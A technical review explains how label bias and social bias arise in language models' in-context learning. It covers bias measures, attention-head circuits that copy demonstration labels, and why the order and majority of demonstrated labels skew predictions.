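# How biases enter in-context learning, and whether knowing their mechanism can guide debiasing of language models

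## What is in-context learning, and which biases are at issue?

In-context learning is the ability of a large language model to perform a task that its prompt specifies, usually through a few worked examples, with no change to the model's weights. A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. With the right prompt, that is enough to make a classifier. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, illustrate this with a prompt that sorts film comments by sentiment:

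```
Input: Subpar acting.    Sentiment: Negative
Input: Beautiful film.   Sentiment: Positive
Input: Amazing.          Sentiment:
```

The first two lines are demonstrations, each made of an input and its label. The last line holds the query, the input that still lacks a label. To get an answer, the user looks up the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative" as the next token and takes the likelier word. Write *x* for the query, *C* for everything that precedes it in the prompt and *Y* for the set of permitted labels. The prediction is then

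$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in Y} \; p(y \mid x, C).$$

Prompting with a few demonstrations goes by the name few-shot, and prompting with none is zero-shot.

The labels in the prompt need not mean anything. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, label pleasant sentences "foo" and complaints "bar", and the models they study answer "bar" to a new complaint. The models must get this pairing from the prompt, because training cannot have supplied it. Gao and Gao score each answer by its margin, which is the log-probability of the first label minus that of the second, measured in nats (natural-log units). A margin of zero means the two labels are equally likely, and a margin of 2 nats means the first is about seven times as likely as the second.

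### Label bias and social bias

Label bias is a tendency to predict some labels more than the inputs warrant, regardless of whom the inputs describe. Zhao and colleagues showed it by replacing "Amazing." in the prompt above with "N/A", which carries no sentiment. An unbiased classifier would split its probability evenly between the two labels. GPT-3, the OpenAI model they tested, gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%, a log-odds advantage of about half a nat.

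Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, measured label bias in two ways across 279 classification tasks and ten models with 7 to 40 billion parameters. The first measure takes the average probability of each label, over test items balanced by true label, and computes how far those averages are from an even split. The second takes the model's accuracy on the items of each true label and divides the standard deviation of these accuracies by the overall accuracy. A model that gets 80% of the "yes" items right and 20% of the "no" items, with equal numbers of each, scores 0.6 on the second measure. Meta's Llama-2 models scored 0.6 or more, averaged over tasks, when the prompt held two demonstrations or none. Eight demonstrations lowered the average score to around 0.4, and adding more had little effect. The two measures can disagree widely. If "yes" is slightly more probable than "no"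 on every item, the average probabilities may be close to even, at 55% and 45%, although the model never answers "no".

Social bias is a different fault, in which predictions differ by social group or follow a stereotype when the task gives no reason for it. WinoBias, a standard test, uses sentences that identify people by occupation and asks which person a pronoun refers to. When the sentence is ambiguous, the right answer is "Unknown", and a model that links "she" to the nurse is following a stereotype. In *Bias after Prompting* (2025), the prompt for this test included three demonstrations: one that fits the stereotype, one that goes against it, and one ambiguous sentence with the answer "Unknown". Llama 3 8B still showed bias, usually more on the ambiguous sentences than on the others.

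Label bias and unequal treatment of groups can each occur without the other. For example, a model that answers "Positive" to every input has the maximum label bias but treats every group alike. Showing the opposite case takes some arithmetic, which requires a measure of unequal treatment.

The usual measure is a group gap, the difference between two groups in some rate. Accuracy is the share of right answers. The true positive rate is the share of truly positive cases that the model labels positive, and the false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that it labels positive. Suppose a model screens 100 men and 100 women for a job, and half of each group is qualified:

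| | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, and labelled so (true positive rate) | 45 of 50 (0.90) | 35 of 50 (0.70) | 0.20 |
| Unqualified, but labelled qualified (false positive rate) | 15 of 50 (0.30) | 5 of 50 (0.10) | 0.20 |
| Right answers (accuracy) | 80 of 100 (0.80) | 80 of 100 (0.80) | 0 |

The model labels 100 of the 200 applicants "qualified", which is the true number, and it correctly classifies 80% of the qualified applicants and 80% of the unqualified ones. It has no label bias by Reif and Schwartz's second measure, yet it rejects 30% of the qualified women and only 10% of the qualified men. The accuracy gap doesn't reflect this difference, because the model makes as many additional errors by accepting unqualified men as it does by rejecting qualified women.

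Accuracy can also differ between groups when the model treats them the same. Suppose 80 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women are qualified, and the model answers "qualified" every time. Its accuracy is 0.80 for men and 0.50 for women, a gap of 0.30. The gap comes from label bias combined with unequal proportions of qualified people, so an accuracy gap alone is weak evidence of social bias.

Papers also differ in how they report these quantities. *FOCUS* (2026), a benchmark for models that read retinal images, uses absolute differences, such as

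$$\Delta_{\mathrm{TPR}} = |\mathrm{TPR}(G_1) - \mathrm{TPR}(G_0)|,$$

with the same form for accuracy and the false positive rate. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (2025) keeps the sign, so that its score runs from −1 to 1 and shows which group loses. For the combined "equalized odds gap", *FOCUS* takes the larger of the true and false positive rate gaps, while *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) adds them up. The model in the table would score 0.20 by one definition and 0.40 by the other.

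Real systems can have both faults at once. *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (2026) tested models that predict outcomes from tables of records and written casenotes. Most of the models had a lower true positive rate for women than for men. The gap was widest in a fine-tuned model (one trained further on these data), probably because the records at times held more than four men for every woman. The zero-shot models also tended to predict the middle class of the scale. The paper suggests that this tendency came from the difficulty of the task or the models' original training, neither of which has to do with gender. These explanations are conjectures from the pattern of results, but they suggest that the two faults have separate causes, so fixing one would not obviously fix the other.

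### Three sources of label bias

Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, sort label biases by the term of *p(y | x, C)* that gives rise to them:

- Vanilla-label bias is a lean towards certain label words whatever the prompt contains, for instance because those words were common in the training text.
- Context-label bias is a lean that comes from the prompt's template and demonstrations, and it includes majority label bias (towards the most frequent label) and recency bias (towards the last one).
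- Domain-label bias is a lean that comes from the typical vocabulary of the task's texts.

The third type was new and is the least intuitive. Fei and colleagues give the example of a model that sorts patients into "sick" and "healthy" from medical descriptions. Such descriptions mostly concern people with health problems, so even their ordinary words are associated with "sick" in the training text, and the model favors that label before any symptom is mentioned. To measure the effect, they gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, random words instead of real inputs. With random English words, the model showed no preference between "hate" and "neutral". With random words from a collection of tweets for hate speech detection, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 and "neutral" 0.05, even though shuffled words don't state anything that could be hateful. On datasets where this effect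 was large, GPT-J rarely did better than guessing.

Vanilla-label and domain-label bias are both part of the model's prior, the preference among labels it has from training before it uses the demonstrations. Context-label bias comes from the prompt. The usual remedy, calibration, estimates the total bias and corrects the label scores for it without identifying its sources.

*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) adds to this list a bias that depends on how many tokens a label has. Earlier work missed it by scoring only the first token. None of the three types concerns the person a text describes, so social bias falls outside the typology, and showing that a finding about label bias also applies to social bias requires separate evidence.

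### The parts of a model, and how researchers test them

Today's leading language models are mostly transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, survey the methods for studying them. At each position in the text the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds two things to it:

$$x^{\text{next}} = x + \text{attention}(x) + \text{feed-forward}(x + \text{attention}(x)).$$

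The formula leaves out some rescaling steps. Because components only add to the stream, a researcher can break a label's final score down into the contributions of individual components. Gao and Gao did this for their prompts, and the contributions summed to the model's score to within 0.05 nats.

Each layer's attention term is the sum of many attention heads. A head copies information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. It weights the earlier positions by how well they match the current one, then adds a transformed version of their information to the current stream. A demonstration can influence the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, only through attention heads. A feed-forward layer (also MLP or FFN) transforms the vector at one position without using information from any other. Many researchers describe these layers as a memory, in which a pattern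 in the stream activates associations learned in training.

The logit lens is a method for inspecting a model's intermediate layers. The model's last step turns the final vector into scores over the vocabulary, and the lens applies this step to a vector from an earlier layer. With the film prompt, it could show the layer at which "Positive" starts to score higher than "Negative". The method relies on early and late layers encoding information in the same way, which is only roughly true. It also cannot establish that the model uses the information the lens reveals.

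Researchers test what a model's components do by intervening on them. *MURANO* (2026), a framework for running such experiments, defines activation patching as taking an internal value from a run on one input, inserting it at the same place in a run on another, and measuring the change in output. For example, one could run the film prompt again with "Dreadful." as the query and copy a single head's output from that run into the original one. If the margin shifts towards "Negative", that output carries information about the query's sentiment. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average over many prompts. Steering adds or removes a direction in the residual stream while the model runs.

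These experiments need controls because disturbing almost any part of a network can change its output. Gao and Gao therefore compare each set of heads with random heads from the same layers, and each steering direction with a random direction of the same size. In one test, removing six heads that they had singled out had no more effect than removing six random ones.

### Why demonstrations matter, and what the 2024 agenda asks

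Zhao and colleagues list the advantages of in-context learning for practitioners: a new prompt immediately gives them a new classifier, writing one takes no technical training, and a single model can serve many tasks. This lets deployers, many of whom cannot retrain the model, choose the demonstrations themselves. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) presents a method for this situation, which queries a closed model with zero-shot or few-shot prompts and uses the label probabilities it returns. With a closed model, a deployer can change the prompt or adjust the scores, but cannot use patching, ablation or steering, which all require access to the model's internals.

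An organisation's past records are an obvious source of demonstrations. Suppose a deployer draws ten demonstrations at random from records with four men to every woman, about the imbalance in the casenote audit. Prompts will include two women on average, and roughly one in nine will include none. The labels may also be skewed if they record past decisions rather than established facts. A deployer can therefore give the model a skewed sample without intending to, although this doesn't prove that the predictions will be skewed.

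In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) set out 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions. The first challenge is that in-context learning is a "black box". They argue that developers who don't know how it works will struggle to predict how it may alter a model's behaviour in deployment. Most of the eight questions listed under this challenge concern theory and training: whether in-context learning is pattern-matching or a learned optimisation procedure, which algorithms and functions a transformer can learn from a prompt, and which properties of the training text produce the ability.

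Two of the questions come close to the subject of bias, but neither mentions it. The sixth is whether interpretability can explain why performance varies across tasks and how prompt style affects it. The eighth ends with how an understanding of training choices could help to "modulate" in-context learning. Societal bias appears some eighty pages later, in a chapter on trustworthiness, where the questions are which biases models contain, how they represent the global south, and how to detect toxic language better. The agenda therefore does not include how demonstrations introduce bias, or whether knowing the mechanism could help to remove it, though it covers most of the topics needed to pose both questions.

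Anwar and colleagues recommended starting on the black box with case studies of narrow tasks under artificial restrictions on the prompt. Gao and Gao's work is one such study. It traces how three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters get from up to twelve demonstrations to an answer in two-class labelling. It leaves out instructions, long-form tasks and problems with many classes. The contrasts it names are topic, sentiment, language, and questions versus statements, none of which involves a social group.

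## How does a model turn demonstrations into a prediction?

Take a prompt of the kind that Gao and Gao use, with food and animals as the classes and arbitrary words as the labels:

```
The bread came out of the oven warm -> foo
An otter slid down the muddy bank -> bar
She stirred cream into the soup -> foo
Two crows fought over a nest -> bar
The noodles needed more chilli oil ->
```

The right answer is "foo". To produce it, a model has to classify each labeled sentence, link that class to the label after the arrow, classify the last sentence, and retrieve the label for its class. The result must reach the final arrow, where the model produces its answer. Since only attention heads can carry it there, most research on the mechanism has looked for the heads that do this.

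### From copying to matching

The best-known candidate mechanism is the induction head. If B followed A earlier in the text and A now appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains that this takes two heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token into the next one. The second, the induction head itself, attends to a position that carries information about the current token and copies the token at that position. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and found that these heads form at the same point in training as a sharp improvement in the use of context. Removing the heads damaged that ability in small models, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large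 Language Models* (2025) tested the heads' causal role in somewhat larger models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Without their induction heads, these models predicted synthetic token sequences at chance, while removing the same number of random heads had little effect.

Literal copying doesn't solve the food prompt, though. The last token is an arrow, and four labels have followed an arrow, two of them "foo" and two "bar". A head that matches on the arrow will attend to all four labels without favouring either word. Copying explains at most why the answer is one of the labels in the prompt. That effect is strong. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, labelled demonstrations with five nonsense words, and the model put 42–67% of its probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog".

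Olsson and colleagues suggested that large models have a looser version of the same mechanism, which matches similar items instead of identical ones. For the food prompt, it would have to match on the class of the sentence. But the word "foo" has nothing to do with food, so some component must first carry information about the class to the label token.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, found evidence of this transfer in GPT-J and the smaller GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters). When they stopped the label words from attending to earlier text in the first five layers, the models' predictions changed considerably. Doing the same in the last five layers, or to random other words, made little difference. In the deeper layers, the amount of attention from the final position to each label word predicted the answer well. Wang and colleagues concluded that information about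 a demonstration gathers at its label, which they call an anchor, and later passes from there to the final position. They pooled all the heads in a layer, so their analysis could not isolate what any one head contributes.

*Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho, Kato and colleagues, 2024) identifies an intermediate step in Llama 3 and Falcon models. The models first gather a sentence's meaning at the token just before the label (the arrow in the food prompt), and attention heads then copy it into the label token. These heads copy just as much when the label is wrong, so they attach a sentence to whatever label comes next.

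### What a label token stores

An attention head determines where to attend by comparing a search vector at the current position with a key at every position up to that one. Most papers call the search vector a "query", but it is unrelated to the query at the end of the prompt. The head copies a different vector, the value, from each position. Because separate learned matrices extract the key and the value from the residual stream, a head can find a token by one piece of information and copy a different one from it.

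Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, proposed that label tokens work this way, with features of the demonstration in the key and the label in the value. Gao and Gao tested the idea with interventions that separate the key from the value. They used Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, all base models, which have had no later training to follow instructions. They built pairs of prompts that are identical token for token except in one span. Because the positions line up, they could patch a key, a value or a head's output from one prompt into the other and measure how much of the difference in margin transferred. They selected each set of heads on one sample of prompts and confirmed it on a new sample.

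Swapping the labels "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt, while leaving its sentences unchanged, moves Qwen's margin by 7.18 nats. Patching only the values at the label tokens, in layers 21 to 29 of 36, reproduces 86% of that shift. In the eight heads that match most sharply, patching the values moves the margin by 2.16 nats in the expected direction, while patching the keys moves it by 0.56 nats in the opposite direction. So the label's identity is encoded in the value. Gao and Gao also report that patching both keys and values at every layer reproduces the full 7.18 nats, but they point out that this isn't evidence about the model, because the two prompts differ only at the label tokens and the same would happen in any transformer, even an untrained one.

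Another pair of prompts keeps the labels but replaces one demonstration's sentence with one of the other class, as if the soup in the third line became a fox. On prompts with six demonstrations, this moved Qwen's margin by 2.87 nats, and patching the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 accounted for 2.35 nats of that shift. This time the effect came through the keys of the eight sharpest heads (0.55 nats), while their values moved the margin slightly the other way. Replacing the sentence with another of the same class moved the margin by only 0.08 nats, so in these prompts a demonstration's wording affects the answer almost only through its class.

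In the food prompt, the first label token holds "food" as its key and "foo" as its value. About twenty attention heads in layers 10 to 23, called "writers", attend from the label back to its sentence and add the class to the label token's residual stream. For each task, they all write along one direction, shared by both labels. No writer accounts for more than 5% of the effect, and the top twenty together account for 64–92%.

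What the writers can store depends on what the model already computes. Gao and Gao tested tasks based on the third letter of a word or a rule about digits, and the models never learned them, however many demonstrations the prompt contained. None of these features was linearly readable at the arrow. On one such task, word parity, they added a class direction by hand at both the label tokens and the query, and accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. Adding it in only one place barely changed accuracy. This is good evidence for matching, which requires the information in both places.

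### Reading the labels that match

Information about the query's class must also reach the final arrow. In Qwen, two heads in layers 22 and 23 carry much of it. Gao and Gao replaced the outputs of these heads with their outputs from a prompt whose query belonged to the other class, which reproduced 40% of the effect of changing the query. In the other two models, more heads are involved. The output of the two Qwen heads is nearly unrelated to the direction stored in the label tokens (a cosine of 0.07), but it lies largely within the set of directions that the next heads respond to.

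Those heads are the "readers", about ninety of them in the upper layers of Qwen. A reader attends from the final arrow to the label tokens whose keys match the query's class, and copies their values. Like any attention head, it uses a softmax: it exponentiates the score of each position and divides by the total. Grouping the positions by type gives the share of attention that falls on the matching labels:

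$$m = \frac{n_m e^{L}}{e^{L_{\text{sink}}} + n_{\text{rest}} + (N - n_m) + n_m e^{L}}$$

Here *N* is the number of label tokens in the prompt, and *n*ₘ is the number whose class matches the query. *L* is the score of a matching label token, on a scale where a non-matching one scores 0 and so has weight 1. *L*_sink is the score of the first position in the prompt, the "attention sink", where a head puts attention that it doesn't use elsewhere. *n*_rest is the combined weight of all other positions.

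The food prompt has four label tokens, and two of them match. Suppose that a reader has *L* = 2, *L*_sink = 2.2 and *n*_rest = 3, which are invented but plausible values. Then

$$m = \frac{2e^{2}}{e^{2.2} + 3 + 2 + 2e^{2}} \approx \frac{14.8}{9.0 + 3 + 2 + 14.8} \approx 0.51.$$

This head puts 51% of its attention on the two "foo" tokens, 7% on the two "bar" tokens, and 31% on the first position. It copies about seven times as much from "foo" as from "bar".

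Gao and Gao fitted the constants for each head on prompts with twelve demonstrations. The formula came within 0.1 of the measured attention for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula is the softmax with its terms grouped, and each head had two adjustable quantities to fit four conditions (*n*_rest and the sink's weight count as one because they enter only as a sum). A better test kept the same constants and predicted attention on prompts with a single label token per class. The median error was 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama.

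The prediction failed with eighteen demonstrations. The median error was 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama, above the limit of 0.07 that Gao and Gao had set, and more than nine in ten heads gave the matching labels less attention than predicted. According to the formula, going from six matching labels out of twelve to nine out of eighteen should raise *m*, because the weights of the sink and the other positions stay the same. But each head gives the matching labels a nearly fixed total amount of attention. One reader, for example, gave 0.18 of its attention to six of them and 0.19 to nine. The formula therefore holds for a given prompt length, and nobody has yet explained why the total is nearly fixed.

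### The signal that opens the read

Arrows also occur in texts without demonstrations, where copying an earlier word would usually be wrong. Gao and Gao found that the models use the label tokens mainly when labels repeat. The models produce the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six.

In Qwen, sixteen heads in layers 1 to 9 detect that a label has appeared before. Other heads, in layers 20 to 23, gather this information at the final arrow as a single direction in the residual stream, the "gate". The gate lowers the sink's score. When Gao and Gao added this direction to prompts in which no label repeats, the sink's score fell by 1.75 to 3.65 nats relative to the matching labels in three strong readers. Random directions of the same size changed it by at most 0.2 nats. In the worked example, closing the gate might raise *L*_sink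 by 3, from 2.2 to 5.2. The share of attention on the matching labels would then drop from 51% to 7%, and the first position would receive 90%. The ratio of attention between "foo" and "bar" would stay the same, but the head would copy very little of either.

The evidence for the gate is less uniform than the evidence for keys and values. Llama still answers with a label on 67% of prompts without repeats, against 10% for Qwen, so its gate is much weaker. It is also unclear how much the sixteen detectors contribute. On prompts with repeated labels, removing them lowered the gate signal from about +18 to zero in one experiment, but only to +13 in another. The signal is about −21 on prompts without repeats, so even the larger estimate leaves about half the difference unexplained. Removing the detectors also weakened the answer on prompts with repeated labels in Qwen, as predicted, but in SmolLM3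 it raised the margin by 0.90 nats. Gao and Gao attribute this to other information that the same heads carry.

An experiment with a tiny transformer suggests that the gate is learned from the training data. Gao and Gao trained a model of 3.4 million parameters from scratch on a synthetic labelling task. When copying a matching label was always correct, the model learned to match but formed no gate. They then changed the training data so that copying helped only when labels repeated, and a gate appeared in all four runs that learned the task. If the large models acquired their gates for the same reason, the gate reflects how often repetition indicates a reliable pattern in ordinary text.

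### Why no single head carries the answer

To measure how much of the answer passes through the readers, Gao and Gao replaced one demonstration's sentence with one from a different class, then patched the outputs of twenty readers from the changed prompt into the original. In Qwen, the patch reproduced 1.08 of the 1.80 nats that separate the two prompts, or 60%, and it reproduced 57% when the labels were "foo" and "bar". Patching the corresponding twenty heads reproduced the whole effect in SmolLM3 and about half of it in Llama. Qwen lost 0.74 nats when twenty readers were removed together and nothing when twenty random heads were removed. It lost only 0.09 nats when the most important single reader was removed.

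Part of the explanation is that each head has a weak output. The direct contribution of head *i* to the margin cannot exceed

$$\frac{m_i \,\lVert W_{OV}^{(i)} \Delta v \rVert \, \lVert w \rVert}{\rho},$$

where *m*ᵢ is its attention to the relevant label tokens, Δ*v* is the difference between what the two labels' tokens hold, and the matrix *W*_OV is the transformation the head applies to what it copies. The vector *w* is the direction that separates the two labels in the model's final scores, and ρ is the overall size of the final vector. In Qwen no head contributed more than 0.2 nats directly. A margin of 1.3 nats therefore takes at least seven heads. When the query changed class, fourteen heads accounted for half of the resulting change in the margin, and it took 46 to account for 80%.

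Weak output does not fully explain why the model needs so many readers. When Gao and Gao removed seventeen of the twenty, prediction worsened by 0.89 nats. Multiplying the output of the remaining three by four reduced that deficit only to 0.46 nats, and multiplying it by eight gave a worse result. The other readers evidently supply something that these three lack. Attention itself does not require so many heads, since the tiny transformer needed only one or two readers. It is not known why training spreads the work across so many heads in larger models.

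Removing a few heads that favour one label can produce an extreme label bias, so accuracy on one label is a poor measure of how much of the matching those heads perform. This affects Yu and Ananiadou's main result, which seems to contradict the findings above. They removed heads in Llama-7B and GPT-J from a group of twelve, about 1% of the total, and accuracy on "foo" and "bar" prompts fell from 87.6% to 24.4%. But six of the twelve heads favour "foo" and six favour "bar", and the 24.4% averages only the cases in which they removed the six that favour the correct label. When they removed the "foo" heads, Llama answered "bar" nearly every time. It got almost none of the "foo" prompts right, while its accuracy on "bar" prompts rose from 89.0% to 99.2%, so its accuracy over both kinds of prompt was about 50%.

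### Do demonstrations become a single vector?

Another line of work describes in-context learning as compressing the demonstrations into a single vector. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) ran prompts with demonstrations and a dummy query, and saved the vector at the final arrow in a middle layer. It then inserted this "task vector" into a run on a new query without demonstrations. Across 18 simple tasks, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital, the models kept about 80–90% of their usual few-shot accuracy, compared with 10–20% without the vector. When the demonstrations showed one task and the inserted vector came from another, the models mostly performed the vector's task.

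In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) traced a similar vector to specific heads. They added up the average outputs of ten heads in GPT-J, mostly in the early-middle layers. On queries that the model could answer with ten demonstrations, inserting this sum into prompts without demonstrations raised accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%. At the end of the prompt, these heads attend mainly to the demonstrations' outputs, which Gao and Gao's readers also attend to.

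A task vector still works after the demonstrations are removed, whereas a reader needs the label tokens to be present when the model processes the query. This difference may come from the tasks studied. A model has already learned the capital of France, so the vector only has to indicate which existing ability to use. The model has no existing link between food and "foo", so the prompt must provide one. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the preceding demonstrations. A reader's output is also a weighted sum over demonstrations, but its weights depend on the query. How well task vectors transfer may also vary. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), function vectors tended to work only when taken from the colon before an answer, and did not transfer to prompts without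 demonstrations in Gemma 3 models.

Whether induction heads matter for labelling depends on which heads count as induction heads. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared them with the heads that produce function vectors in twelve models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two sets overlapped little or not at all. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy no more than removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads hurt it substantially. Yin and Steinhardt think their results differ from those of Olsson and colleagues mainly because the older work measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, instead of few-shot accuracy.

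The usual test for an induction head measures literal copying on a repeated sequence of random tokens. Gao and Gao's reader heads look like induction heads that match on class, so they may not score well on this test. In Llama, the heads that scored highest kept the readers' attention on the sink, and removing these high-scoring heads raised the margin by about a nat. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads begin as induction heads during training, so matching on meaning may develop from matching on identical tokens.

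Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, divide the heads' roles differently from Gao and Gao. In six models of 3 to 34 billion parameters, they distinguish heads that make all the permitted labels more likely from heads that favour the correct one. Induction heads were mostly in the first group. The heads in the second group attend more to the text of the query, whereas Gao and Gao's readers select the label by attending to the label tokens. Part of this difference may be in naming, because Gao and Gao also find heads that attend to the query's text and write its class at the arrow. But Yang and colleagues used standard tasks such as sentiment, where the query alone is often enough for a model to predict the right label.

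### Retrieval or learning?

Gao and Gao conclude that in-context learning in their setting is retrieval, because they found no step that resembles fitting a rule. *Learning without training* (2025) puts forward what looks like the opposite view, that demonstrations act like a temporary update to the weights of a feed-forward layer. Let *a* be the vector that enters the layer without the demonstrations, δ what attention adds because of them, and *W* the layer's first weight matrix. Then

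$$W(a + \delta) = \left(W + \frac{W\delta a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}\right) a.$$

The right-hand side is the same layer with changed weights and no demonstrations. This is an identity, true of any δ, so it can't conflict with an account of how the heads compute δ. In fact, for a simplified form of attention without the softmax, the paper writes the effect of the context as

$$\delta = \Big(\sum_y v_y k_y^{\top}\Big)\, q,$$

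where *k* and *v* are the keys and values of the context tokens and *q* is the search vector. This amounts to a lookup in a key-value memory. For someone trying to predict which label will win, the useful information is what the keys and values contain, and that has to come from experiments.

### How complete is the account?

Label tokens are probably not the only route by which demonstrations affect the prediction. In Llama 3 8B, Cho and colleagues cut all attention from the demonstrations' labels to the final position, on tasks with meaningful labels. Accuracy fell by 10 points from 68.6%. Leaving out the demonstrations altogether lowered it by 18 points, so some of their benefit must reach the prediction another way. One candidate is attention from one arrow to the next, since each arrow already holds the result of the demonstrations before it. Gao and Gao's arbitrary labels make the lookup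 easier to isolate, but may also exaggerate its role in ordinary use.

Gao and Gao tested their list of heads by replacing the output of every other head at the final position. The rest of the prompt ran as usual, so the test doesn't show how the label tokens acquire their contents. The result depended heavily on the replacement. The listed heads did no better than random ones when the replacements were average outputs from natural text, but with outputs from matched prompts, 79 heads kept about 60% of Qwen's margin. An enlarged list of 189 heads, about a sixth of the total, produced more than twice the full model's margin. The listed heads are sufficient to produce the answer, but they don't reproduce the model's confidence, because many of the omitted heads work against the label that the readers copy.

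The same kinds of heads appear in Qwen models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B, when the labels are meaningful words, the 189 heads from the base model still preserve 79% of the part of the margin that depends on the demonstrations.

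## Why do the number, order and wording of demonstrated labels skew predictions?

In 2021, Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-3 sets of four labelled film reviews and tested every possible order of each set. With the 2.7-billion-parameter version, reordering the same four reviews could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%. They attributed much of this variation to majority label bias, a tendency to predict the most frequent label in the prompt, and recency bias, a tendency to predict the label that appears last.

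The last demonstration's label could outweigh the majority label. When three positive comments were followed by one negative comment, the model answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time, although only half of the test comments were negative. The same pattern appeared in a task without fixed labels, where the model completed sentences such as "Obama was born in". Half of its answers repeated one of the four demonstrated answers, about twice as many as should have, and it overused the last demonstrated answer nearly twice as much as the first. On a task with 14 topics, going from no demonstrations to one lowered average accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%, because the model often repeated that demonstration's label.

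Zhao and colleagues also found that these biases mostly shift the label scores without changing how the inputs rank. With one skewed prompt, GPT-3 called too many comments positive, but it would have reached 94% accuracy if "Positive" had required a probability of 0.68 instead of 0.5, a shift of about 0.75 nats in log-odds. An explanation of these biases therefore has to account for a roughly constant shift towards one label across queries.

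Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, found that reordering the demonstrations could move accuracy from chance to near the state of the art in models of every size they tested. An order that worked well for one model did not carry over to another, so the effect must depend partly on how each model processes the demonstrations.

### How strong are the effects in recent models?

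Accuracy swings as large as those reported in 2021 now look unusual. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open models of 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and OpenAI's small GPT-5 Nano on classification, mathematics and general knowledge. For each task they drew ten sets of demonstrations and ran each set in ten orders. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 2.0 percentage points across orders of the same set and 2.3 points across different sets. If the results are roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of ten orders would be about six points apart. Larger models were usually steadier, but GPT-5 Nano was more sensitive to order than most of the open models.

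These figures probably understate label bias, because the classification prompts contained two demonstrations of every class, so no label was in the majority. Accuracy can also stay the same when a model's bias toward a label changes. A model that gets 90% of positive and 70% of negative comments right can have the same accuracy as one with the two rates reversed, even though the first favors the positive label and the second favors the negative one.

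*BiasICL* (2025) measured how the proportion of positive labels skews predictions in models that read medical images. It kept the number of demonstrations constant and raised the share with a positive label. The models then predicted the positive label more often, and the increase was nearly linear, both for malignancy in skin images and for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. The exceptions were two X-ray results where every demonstration was positive. The nearly linear increase suggests that each extra positive label contributes separately to the prediction, as one would expect from the attention mechanism.

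### Why frequent labels gain attention

Reader heads copy labels by attending to them, and Yu and Ananiadou used this to explain majority label bias. Each label token receives its own share of attention, so a label that occurs more often receives more in total.

Take four demonstrations with label A, two with label B, and a query of class B. As before, let a non-matching label token have weight 1 and a matching one weight *e*ᴸ. The two labels then receive attention in the ratio

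$$\frac{\text{attention on B}}{\text{attention on A}} = \frac{2e^{L}}{4}.$$

B wins only if *e*ᴸ is greater than 2, which means that *L* must exceed 0.69 nats. With *n*_A and *n*_B demonstrations of each label, the logarithm of the attention on A relative to B is

$$\ln\frac{n_A}{n_B} + L \;\;\text{(A query)}, \qquad \ln\frac{n_A}{n_B} - L \;\;\text{(B query)}.$$

The imbalance adds the same term, ln(*n*_A/*n*_B), whichever class the query belongs to. This only approximately matches the constant shift in GPT-3's scores, because a head's effect on the margin depends on the difference in attention, not the logarithm of the ratio.

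The next table gives that difference, with positive values favouring the right label. It uses the invented constants from the earlier worked example, where the first position and all other text have a combined weight of about 12. The sharp head has *L* = 2 and the weak head has *L* = 0.3.

| Head | Demonstrations | A query | B query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 3 A, 3 B | +0.52 | +0.52 |
| Sharp | 4 A, 2 B | +0.63 | +0.35 |
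| Weak | 3 A, 3 B | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| Weak | 4 A, 2 B | +0.18 | −0.07 |

The sharp head still favors the right label for a B query, though less strongly. The weak head now favors A for every query. Gao and Gao put a single reader's preference for matching labels at 0.2–0.4 nats, a weight ratio of 1.2 to 1.5, so a two-to-one majority of the other label would outweigh it. Their sharpest readers place 60–80% of their attention on the matching labels in balanced two-class prompts and should still favor those labels against the same majority. The size of a whole model's bias toward the majority label would depend on its mix of sharp and weak readers.

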